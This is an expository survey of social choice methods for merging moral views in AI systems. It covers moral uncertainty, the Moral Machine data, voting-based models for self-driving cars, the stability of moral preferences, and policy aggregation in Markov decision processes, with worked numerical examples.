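Before the argument appears, there is a 0.5 chance that it will favour T₁. If it does, Ruth will have 0.6 credence in T₁, so the chance that T₁ is true and the argument favours it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Since her credence in T₁ is now 0.5, the argument has a 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 chance of favouring T₁ if T₁ is true. According to T₁, then, always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down is worth 4. The calculation for T₂ is the same, so Ruth can be certain in advance that her rule requires a plan that is worse according to both theories.

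Each comparison is made within one theory, so the argument needs no common scale. It works whenever Ruth's credence will shift by less than 25 percentage points. In this example, the argument's conclusion affects which options Ruth will face, which may seem odd. Gustafsson also gives a longer example without this feature. In it, a chance event determines which theory stands to gain one unit from going up while the other stands to lose five, and the favourite theory's plan is again worse according to both theories.

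Ruth could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Neither theory would then recommend going up in both cases, since under T₁ she should go up only if the argument favours T₁, and under T₂ only if it favours T₂. Gustafsson objects that she would have to ignore the new argument when she acted. He also sees no reason why the moment she made the plan should have special authority over later ones.

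A similar calculation applies to groups, although Gustafsson does not discuss them. Suppose two parties with the values in the table are equally likely to be in power, and the governing party always does what it thinks best. Each party then gets 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an expected average of 3, whereas compromise would give both 4. Drawing lots once and putting the winner in charge permanently would be better, but still worse than compromise. The winner would go up only when this suited it, and would average 4.5 while the loser averaged 2.5, so each party expects 3.5 before the draw. Everyone may therefore prefer a compromise to a lottery, even if the value system picked at random is coherent.

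### The need for a common scale

Gustafsson finds that several other methods fail in Ruth's case. Choosing the option most likely to be right also leads her to go up both times, as does the Borda rule with each theory's scores weighted by credence. Two others rescale the theories before averaging them, either by giving the best and worst options the same values in every theory or by giving the values the same spread in every theory. With only two options, these methods also favour whichever theory is more credible.

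He argues that no method of this kind could do better. Without a common scale, in either case Ruth knows only that two theories disagree and that one is slightly more credible, so she has no reason not to follow the more credible one. A method could avoid this result only by taking account of options no longer open to her.

Maximizing expected moral value does avoid it. This method multiplies each theory's value for an option by Ruth's credence in that theory and adds the results. If a unit of value means the same in both theories, then when the argument favours T₁, going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and going down is worth 4, so she goes down. She also goes down when the argument favours T₂.

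But it is unclear why a unit in one theory should equal a unit in the other. Gustafsson's example is total and average utilitarianism. If a policy raised the well-being of each of 8 billion people by one unit, the total would rise by 8 billion and the average by one. If the units are equal, average utilitarianism has almost no influence, and any other exchange rate seems arbitrary. Adler's doubt about comparing how much different people have at stake morally also applies to comparing theories that one person is considering.

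Some philosophers propose that all theories measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that the problem would then reappear as a question about how to divide credence between versions of the same theory. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice while one assigned ten times as much value to everything as the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism don't favour either version, so Ruth would have no reason to divide her credence between them in any particular way. Yet the division would affect how much weight utilitarianism received relative to its rivals.

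Even an arbitrary exchange rate is useful if Ruth never changes it. Let one unit of T₂ be worth k units of T₁. When the argument favours T₁, she goes up only if k is less than 0.5. When it favours T₂, she goes up only if k is more than 2. No value of k makes her go up in both cases, so she never follows the plan that is worse according to both theories. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected moral value might still be the best approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary. Alternatively, he suggests, it may be irrational to be uncertain between moral theories at all.

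For a group, an average with a fixed exchange rate k can therefore be coherent over time without being fair. Setting k at 0.1 instead of 10 changes who gets their way, and the members would have to agree on k before they could use the average.

### The moral parliament

Newberry and Ord develop a proposal by Nick Bostrom for finding compromises without a common scale. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with very little support never wins by chance.

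Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and permits only the pie, and 30 percent in one that also counts the welfare of vertebrates and permits only the linguine. She has 10 percent credence in a theory that counts all animals and permits only the curry, and 20 percent in a ban on pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly, but they grant that the example isn't detailed enough to prove this.

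Whether a parliament would help Ruth depends on when it meets. If it meets after the new argument has appeared, the favoured theory has 60 of 100 delegates. These delegates expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 from voting for up, more than the 4 they would get from a compromise, so they refuse to bargain and Ruth goes up. If it meets beforehand, each side has 50 delegates and values its favourite plan at 4.6 and the other side's at 2.8. An even chance of either is worth 3.7, so both sides prefer to agree on always going down, which is worth 4. But this is again a plan made in advance, and Ruth would have to keep to it after hearing the argument.

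Newberry and Ord acknowledge that a parliament that takes decisions one at a time can produce cycles like the one in the flood, or a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Both problems disappear if the parliament settles every decision of a person's life in a single session, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

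## A voting system built from the Moral Machine experiment

A more practical approach than a moral parliament is to ask people about a few dilemmas, predict from their answers what they would choose in others, and merge the predictions. The best-known attempt uses more than a million people's answers about self-driving cars that cannot avoid a fatal crash.

### The survey

In June 2016, researchers, several of them at the MIT Media Lab, launched a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and asked them to choose which of two groups would die. Each group had one to five characters drawn from 20 types, including a pregnant woman, a doctor and a dog.

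*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the design and results. Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested the effects of the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each. The dilemmas also varied in whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

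The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, and Awad and colleagues found that none of the nine preferences reversed when they split these visitors by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion.

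Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a "Southern" one made up mostly of Latin American countries. This preference for the young also conflicts with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

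These findings describe average preferences, one factor at a time. A car would need a function that makes a choice when the factors conflict, for example when it must hit either two adults crossing legally or two children crossing illegally.

### Learning one voter's function

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a function from an earlier version of the data, with 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people. Their method collects each voter's choices between pairs of options, learns a model of each voter, combines the models into one, and uses the combined model to choose when a new dilemma arises. They intend it only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what to do.

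A situation in this system is any finite set of possible crash outcomes, called options. Each option x is a list of 23 numbers that record how many characters of each type are involved, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Voter i has a weight for each number, and βᵢ is the list of these weights. The voter's score for an option is βᵢ·x, which is the sum of the numbers after each is multiplied by its weight.

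The model also allows for some randomness, so a voter usually but not always picks the option with the higher score. The probability that voter i chooses x over z is

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·z),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If x is one point ahead, it is 84 percent, and if x is two points ahead, it is 98 percent. The learning step finds the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

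Suppose Rosa has answered three dilemmas. She spared one child rather than one adult, two adults rather than one child, and one adult crossing legally rather than one child crossing illegally. If we score options by whom they spare, these answers fit weights of 1 for each adult, 1.5 for each child and 0.8 for a legal crossing. Rosa has never seen a choice between two children crossing illegally and two adults crossing legally. Sparing the children scores 2 × 1.5 = 3, and sparing the adults scores 2 × 1 + 0.8 = 2.8. The model therefore predicts she would spare the children, though with a probability of only 58 percent.

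But a weight of 1.3 for each child would fit her three answers too, and the adults would then win by 2.8 to 2.6, so Rosa's answers don't determine what her function returns in the new dilemma. The real data have the same problem, because the average voter made about 14 choices and the model has 23 weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues measured the effect of having few answers per voter by simulating voters whose weights they knew. With ten features and 30 choices per voter, the learned models produced the right group decision 84.3 percent of the time. With 20 features, which is closer to the real case, this fell to 74.6 percent, but rose to 88.2 percent with 100 choices per voter. The researchers acknowledge that 14 choices per voter may not be enough. Kim and colleagues later reduced the problem by assuming all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each person's answers help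 estimate everyone else's weights. This improves predictions on average, but it fills gaps in an unusual person's function with more typical views.

The model also assumes that every additional life counts for the same amount. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) lists wrong assumptions about how people decide as one of three obstacles to modelling moral preferences, along with random variation in their answers and changes of mind after the first few decisions. It cites a study by Cohen and Ahn, who tried several kinds of model on people's answers to moral dilemmas and found that exponential functions often fitted best. Unstable early answers also matter here, because most Moral Machine voters gave few later ones.

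### Combining the voters

Noothigattu and colleagues average the 1.3 million voters' models in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run them all. Each weight in the combined model is the mean of the voters' weights, and the car chooses the option with the highest score. Since every option has a single score, the choices always fit a ranking, and the cycle from the flood example cannot occur. The system achieves this by giving up issuewise independence, so a voter's influence on one dilemma depends on their answers to others.

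This is an average of value systems, so it has the usual drawbacks of averaging, and it needs a common scale. Suppose the models of Nina, Omar and Pia each assign 2 to that person's favourite group, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. All three groups then average 1, so they tie. If Pia's scores are doubled, giving C 4, A 2 and B 0, the totals become 5 for C, 4 for A and 3 for B, which is Pia's own ranking.

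Doubling a voter's scores doesn't change which group she prefers in any situation, but it raises the probability the model assigns to her choosing that group. A voter whose answers vary less at random therefore tends to get larger weights, and so more influence on the average. The system in effect puts voters on a common scale based on how predictable they are, and it is not obvious why predictable people should have more say about whom a car hits.

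Noothigattu and colleagues use a theorem about voting rules to justify choosing the option with the highest score. Because the combined model is random, it gives every ranking of the available options some probability, which they interpret as the share of voters who hold that ranking. They say that option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In their model, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score.

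If a voting rule treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalizes an option for moving up in somebody's ranking, then it cannot choose b and reject a when a swap-dominates b. If it did, we could raise b and lower a in some of the rankings until the two had exactly exchanged places across the electorate's rankings. These changes can't help a, so a would still lose. But a would now have the support that b had before, so it would have to win, which is a contradiction.

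Plurality vote, the Borda rule and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. The option with the highest score wins or ties for first under all of them, so the designers don't have to choose between them. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) finds that the same option wins under other definitions of dominance, including one in which an option dominates another if a majority prefers it.

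This agreement between voting rules is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from the averaging. Among the real Nina, Omar and Pia, no group swap-dominates another. For example, Nina's ranking A-B-C has one supporter and B-A-C has none, which favours A over B. But Omar's ranking B-C-A has one supporter and A-C-B has none, which favours B over A. An electorate generated from one averaged list of weights never contains this conflict, since it is in effect one typical person with some random variation.

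Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that choices are stable under the Borda rule and under Copeland's rule, which selects the option that beats the most others in pairwise votes. Stability means that the winning option still wins if other options drop out. They want this property because a car will face many different sets of options and could otherwise make "glaringly inconsistent choices". Stability also means that the system can never follow a code like that of Sen's polite guest, who takes the medium slice of cake only when there is a bigger one.

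### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers compared the combined model with a slower procedure to check how much the averaging loses. They repeatedly picked a random voter, generated a ranking from that voter's model, and applied the Borda rule to all the rankings. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the combined model chose the same winner as the slower procedure 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten.

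The two procedures can pick different winners when a minority has a strong preference. Suppose x is 0.6 points behind z in two voters' models and 1.5 points ahead in a third voter's. The average lead is 0.1, so x wins in the combined model. In the slower procedure, the first two voters each choose x 27 percent of the time and the third does so 93 percent of the time. The average is 49 percent, so x narrowly loses.

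Both procedures rely on the same learned models, so their agreement is no evidence that the models describe the voters correctly. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test dilemmas. Better evidence about individual models comes from a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees compared possible recipients, many of them making as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. These people knew the subject well and answered carefully, which is harder to assume of visitors to a website.

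Developers now use a similar method to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit one scoring function to all the comparisons, without modelling each person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, this function ranks the responses exactly as the Borda rule does.

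It therefore fails independence too, and adding a near-copy of one response can change the result. Suppose 60 people prefer response x to response y and 40 prefer y to x. If we add a slightly worse paraphrase of y, 60 people rank the responses x, y, paraphrase, and 40 rank them y, paraphrase, x. With two points for first place and one for second, x has 120 points and y has 60 + 80 = 140, so y now wins instead of x.

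### Three decisions that designers cannot avoid

In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2017) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for such a system to find. The result depends on whose views count and how the designers measure and combine them. Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation.

The Moral Machine gave standing to anyone who visited the website. These visitors were not a representative sample, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries Awad and colleagues compared. If every voter has the same weight, the country with the most respondents counts more than 4,000 times as much as the one with the fewest. Giving every country the same weight would be just as easy, and it might change whom the car hits, since the clusters differ about age. Neither method gives a say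 to future generations or animals. Baum points out that even how fast a car normally drives affects people outside it, because driving faster can increase pollution. A car that learns how to drive from its passengers therefore leaves out the views of most of the people it affects.

The way we measure people's moral views matters because those views are not consistent. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much less people value gains and losses that come later. The estimated rates ranged from −6 percent a year, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing. Some of this variation seems to come from the method of measurement. The method also matters for an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that watches her drive will learn to speed, while a car that asks her how people should drive will learn to save energy, and either lesson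 could be taken as her real view.

Baum's examples of aggregation include the majority cycle and "protected" values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. If one person thinks pollution above some level is always wrong, and another thinks restricting how people drive is always wrong, giving both views infinite strength produces no answer, while giving them finite strength misrepresents what both people think. The linear model of a voter gives every value finite strength, so it cannot represent the view that a human life outweighs any number of dogs.

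The designers have to make these decisions themselves, because the system can't consult anyone until they do. Baum compares this with extending the right to vote. In the United States, men had to vote to give women the vote, so the outcome depended on who already had standing.

One reply, which Baum largely accepts, is that every alternative requires similar decisions. Someone who programs a car to follow utilitarianism has to decide whether the welfare of future people and animals counts, how to measure welfare, and how to add it up. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer a fixed moral theory to a vote, but it does show that designers who use a vote still have to think about ethics. Baum allows that voting may reduce how much designers impose their own views, which is a reason in its favour.

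The designers decide a lot before anyone votes, because they choose which features the system considers. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that people may object to considering a victim's sex or profession. The designers could remove those features, or remove age to comply with the German rule, but they would be overruling the voters.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that voting only moves the moral judgment elsewhere. Their example is the famous wartime photograph of a naked, burned girl in Vietnam. A moderator deciding whether to remove it from a website has to weigh the girl's dignity and the shock to viewers against the picture's historical importance. If the website holds a vote instead, somebody still has to weigh these considerations, but it is harder to see who did so and how.

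*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* also warns about voters who lie or vote several times. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum considers the slower method of changing society's values to bias the systems that learn from them.

### Whether people give the same answers twice

Learning a person's moral function from a survey assumes that the person has one. The Moral Machine can't test this assumption, because it drew most of its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities and a visitor almost never saw the same dilemma twice.

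In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) deliberately repeated the same questions. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and facts changed to make them harder to recognize.

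In the larger of two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, the 52 participants who completed enough sessions were at least 99 percent consistent on the three questions where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial questions, they departed from their usual answers 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five were perfectly consistent throughout. The researchers also report earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their answers about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

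The inconsistency doesn't seem to come from carelessness. On the controversial questions, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. The voter model that Noothigattu and colleagues use predicts this pattern, because the chance of choosing either option approaches 50 percent as the scores get closer. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with a stable set of weights. A person may also consider both patients acceptable choices, and a function that can return several permissible options would then describe them better than one that must return a single option.

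Another test suggests that the weights themselves may change. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, using one type of model, two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time on average, while models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models of those answers agreed 88.6 percent of the time. They take the nine-point gap between 88.6 and 79.6 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to another.

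Averaging over many people cancels some of this variation, but it helps least when opinion is evenly divided. On one kidney question, 52.9 percent of all answers favoured one patient, while individuals gave their less usual answer about 14 percent of the time. With such a small sample, it is hard to be sure that this patient would win again. The participants were members of the American public with nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might answer either more or less consistently.

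### Merging views when the context matters

People who took part in the Moral Machine knew exactly who would die, but real cars have to work with uncertain predictions, and some moral theories depend on predictions more than others. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a theory's weight should depend on how well it can be applied in the situation at hand. They show that weighting theories this way can violate the weak Pareto condition, which requires that if every theory rates one option above another, the merged result does too.

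In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save only one of two rooms. The left room contains insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot has little time or computing power, and it wrongly predicts that the blockade will last.

The robot's designers give a credence of 0.6 to act utilitarianism, under which the robot calculates the consequences of each act. They give 0.4 to two-level utilitarianism, under which the robot follows a rule if there is one and otherwise calculates the consequences. The rule about saving lives applies to the patient, but there is no rule about insulin. The left room scores one point higher under both theories.

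| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Value under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value under two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Merged value with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Merged value with the adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Szabo and Modgil adjust each credence by multiplying it by the reliability of the theory's evaluation of that option, which is 0.1 if the evaluation needs a calculation and 1 if it follows a rule. For the left room, both theories need a calculation, so their credences become 0.06 and 0.04, which are 0.6 and 0.4 again once rescaled to add up to 1. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism's rule applies, so the credences are 0.06 and 0.4, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling. The merged value of the right room is then 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, about 2.61, and the robot saves the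 patient although both theories rate the insulin higher.

The violation occurs when the merger takes context into account. With the original credences, the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2, as the Pareto condition requires. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same violation can occur with any sufficiently flexible merging method and adjustment, including the usual method of maximizing expected moral value.

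They consider it harmless and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. In their account, every department admitted a larger share of female applicants than of male ones, but the university as a whole admitted a larger share of men because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The robot's two theories correspond to the departments, and the two rooms correspond to men and women. The right room wins because most of its weight comes from the theory that gives high values to both rooms.

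A good reason not to defer to the theories' agreement here is that both prefer the insulin because of the same unreliable forecast. Their agreement is therefore no better evidence than the forecast itself. Dietrich and List's jury theorems have the same limitation when one misleading report influences many voters.

However, when credences differ between options, the result depends on where each theory puts its zero as well as on the size of its units, and it is hard to see what could make one zero correct. Suppose we add one point to both of act utilitarianism's values, so that the left room has 2 and the right room has 1. The theory still prefers the left room by one point, and with the original credences the change would not affect the result. With the adjusted credences, the left room now has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 and the right room has 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.74, so the robot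 now saves the insulin.

The designers could instead account for the poor forecast within each theory. If the robot knows that its forecast about the blockade is unreliable, both theories should assign less value to saving the insulin. They might then rank saving the patient above saving the insulin, in which case saving the patient would no longer violate the Pareto condition.

Szabo and Modgil see adjusted credences as only a partial remedy. They also want systems to learn people's reasons by talking with them, since a number for each option leaves out the theory's reasoning. In one of their examples, a holiday assistant reminds Sally that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns when each consideration applies, which it could not have learned from her choice of destination.

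A similar conversation could help with the car. Suppose survey respondents say that a car in a tunnel should crash into the wall, killing its passenger, to save three pedestrians. On the road, the car may have room to scrape along the wall instead, possibly injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. Szabo and Modgil suggest that killing the passenger may then be more than morality requires, even if it would still do the least harm overall. We can't tell from the survey answers alone whether respondents thought the sacrifice was right in itself or accepted it only because they had no milder option.

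## Merging policies when choices follow one another

Many real choices affect what comes next, unlike those on the Moral Machine website, where visitors judged each crash separately and their answers did not affect which crash they saw next. A hospital that gives a patient its last ventilator today has none to offer tomorrow, and a boat that crosses a flood can't immediately help the people it left behind. In such cases an agent needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every state the process might reach.

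Suppose the flood has cut a valley into a north side and a south side. Each hour the boat can either search the side it is on or ferry people across, which leaves it on the other side. Nina wants it to search the north, Omar wants it to search the south, and Pia wants as many crossings as possible. Each has a policy that best serves their own aim.

| Boat's position | Nina | Omar | Pia | Majority |
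|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Search | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| South | Cross | Search | Cross | Cross |

If the crew follows the majority in each state, the boat crosses every hour and never searches anywhere. Nina and Omar get nothing they want, although each voted with the majority once. Nina votes to cross from the south only so that the boat can search the north afterwards, but voting state by state counts her vote as if she wanted to cross for its own sake.

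### States, policies and occupancy measures

The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving to each state after taking a given action in a given state. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A reward function R(s, a) gives the value of taking action a in state s, and here each member of the group has their own reward function.

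States correspond to situations and actions to options, so a policy that always picks the same action in a given state is a moral function. A policy π can also be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s.

The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Suppose the boat crosses with probability 1/4 when it is in the north and 1/2 when in the south. In the long run, it must cross equally often in each direction. If it spends a share p of its time in the north, then p/4 = (1 − p)/2, so p = 2/3.

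| Share of time | Search | Cross | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| South | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The table also determines the policy. The boat is in the north for 2/3 of all hours and crosses from there in 1/6 of all hours, so when it is in the north it crosses with probability (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4. A member's average reward is the sum of d(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. In another version of the model, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the occupancy measure discounts later hours in the same way.

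Any list of non-negative shares is a valid occupancy measure if the shares add up to 1 and the agent enters each state as often as it leaves. These conditions define a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For the boat, the polytope is a triangle, because only three shares matter, those of the time it spends searching the north, searching the south and crossing. Each corner is one member's ideal, and all other points are compromises among these ideals.

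### Harsanyi's theorem

The obvious way to find a compromise is to add up everyone's utilities and choose the policy with the highest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about prospects, which assign chances to possible outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state it with two assumptions:

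- The group and each of its members evaluate prospects as expected utility theory requires. They can compare any two prospects, and their comparisons are transitive. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides of a comparison never changes which is better (independence). No prospect is infinitely better or worse than another (continuity).
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for someone, it is better for the group (Ex-Ante Pareto).

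If both hold, there are positive weights wᵢ such that the group ranks prospects by the weighted sum w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, where uᵢ is member i's expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk apply the theorem to people's well-being, but the same proof works if uᵢ represents a member's moral view.

In their proof, Ann and Bob each get a piece of fruit, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is the number a that makes her indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry, s, is defined the same way. On the group's scale, a banana each has utility 1 and a coconut each has utility 0. The problem is to find x, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

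Two prospects each depend on the toss of a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the two prospects are equally good.

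The first prospect is worth x/2 to the group. Let w be the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v its utility for the reverse. Giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut is then worth aw, and giving Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut is worth sv, so the second prospect is worth (aw + sv)/2. So x = aw + sv, which is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

The theorem shows that a group with a given profile must be maximizing some weighted sum, but it does not determine the weights. It is therefore not an aggregation rule and does not contradict Arrow's theorem. Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds when members report utilities instead of rankings, as long as nobody can compare one member's scale with another's.

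Each assumption also has critics. Someone who would never trade a human life for any number of dogs violates continuity. Peter Diamond rejected independence because of its consequences for fairness. If two patients need the same kidney and it would be equally good to give it to either, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing it to one of them, though many people think the coin is fairer. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. One reason for doubt is that the utilities come from people's attitudes to gambles, so they may not measure how well off people are or how strongly they hold their moral views.

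### Rescaling one person's rewards

The open weights matter in practice. Suppose Nina's reward is 5 for each hour searching the north, Omar's is 4 for each hour searching the south, and Pia's is 3 for each hour crossing.

| Activity | Nina | Omar | Pia | Total | Total with Omar's rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search north | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Search south | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Cross | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

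With the original numbers, the boat should always search the north. If we double Omar's rewards, it should always search the south, even though Omar still ranks every policy and every gamble between policies as before. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that we cannot tell which numbers are right by watching how people act. If a reward function explains someone's behaviour, so does that function multiplied by any positive number. The same problem arises when one person compares the strength of two moral theories.

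Even if a group agrees on the weights, keeping them fixed may not suit members who have different beliefs. Suppose Nina is 90 percent sure the river will rise tonight, and Omar is 90 percent sure it won't. If they agree that the boat will follow Nina's policy if the river rises and Omar's if it doesn't, each expects a 90 percent chance of getting their way, which both prefer to sharing the boat equally. A sum with fixed weights cannot produce this agreement, because the weights have to change once they see whether the river rose. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that efficient policies for people with different beliefs generally shift priority in this way, and that Harsanyi's fixed weights apply when the members share the same beliefs.

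Members may also differ in how much they care about the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that such a group generally needs a reward function that depends on more than the current state and action. Suppose Nina's weight starts at 2 and halves every hour, while Omar's starts at 1 and falls by a tenth every hour. Nina outweighs Omar for the first two hours, but in the third he outweighs her, 0.81 to 0.5. If the group restarted the calculation in the third hour, it would favour Nina again and abandon its plan. To keep to the plan, it has to remember how much time has passed.

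*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for Markov decision processes. The original theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every possible lottery over them. A Markov decision process can unfold in infinitely many ways, and only some lotteries result from a policy.

Many attractive aims are not weighted sums of rewards. If the three rescuers' rewards are on the same scale, making the worst-off rescuer as well off as possible means giving each activity a third of the boat's time. No single reward function makes that policy the only optimal one, because average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so some corner of the triangle is always at least as good as any point inside it.

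### Ranking policies by volume

Voting rules such as the Borda rule avoid the scaling problem because they use only rankings. But there are far too many deterministic policies for each member to rank in practice. A process with 243 states and six actions has 6²⁴³ of them, a number with 190 digits.

Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead of counting policies. A member's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies the member likes no more than that one. This share is also the probability that a policy drawn at random from the polytope would be no better for that member. Doubling a member's rewards doesn't change these shares.

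In the boat example, volume means area. If the boat spends a share v of its time on a member's favourite activity, the policies that member prefers to this one form a smaller triangle with (1 − v)² of the total area. The member's rank for the policy is therefore 1 − (1 − v)². An equal split (v = 1/3) gives every member a rank of 5/9, or about 56 percent.

The Borda rule chooses the policy with the highest sum of ranks. No policy has a higher sum than the equal split, which has 5/3, while each corner has only 1. So the Borda rule chooses a compromise here, whereas adding up the rewards favoured one member completely.

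Under approval voting, a member approves of every policy whose rank is at least a threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 0.5, a member must get the boat at least about 29 percent of the time to approve of a policy, so all three can approve of the same one. At 0.7, each needs 45 percent, so at most two can. At 1, each member approves only of their own ideal policy, so the rule becomes a plurality vote and the three ideals tie. Raising α therefore means that fewer members can approve of the winning policy, but those who do get more time with the boat.

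The proportional veto core gives a coalition with a given share of the members the power to veto the same share of the policies. For example, a coalition of two-thirds of the members can block a policy if more than one-third of the polytope consists of alternatives they all prefer to it. A single member out of three can block a policy only if they prefer more than two-thirds of the polytope to it. In the boat example, the policies that no coalition can block are those that give each activity between about 18 and 58 percent of the time.

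Alamdari and colleagues use an existing method to find a policy in the core. The members take turns, each removing the part of the remaining polytope that they like least, up to almost 1/n of the original volume. The result depends on the order. If Nina goes first, Omar second and Pia last, the resulting policy spends very close to 18 percent of the time on Nina's activity, 24 percent on Omar's and 58 percent on Pia's. No coalition can block this policy, but Pia gets more than three times as much time as Nina because she goes last.

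### Quantile fairness

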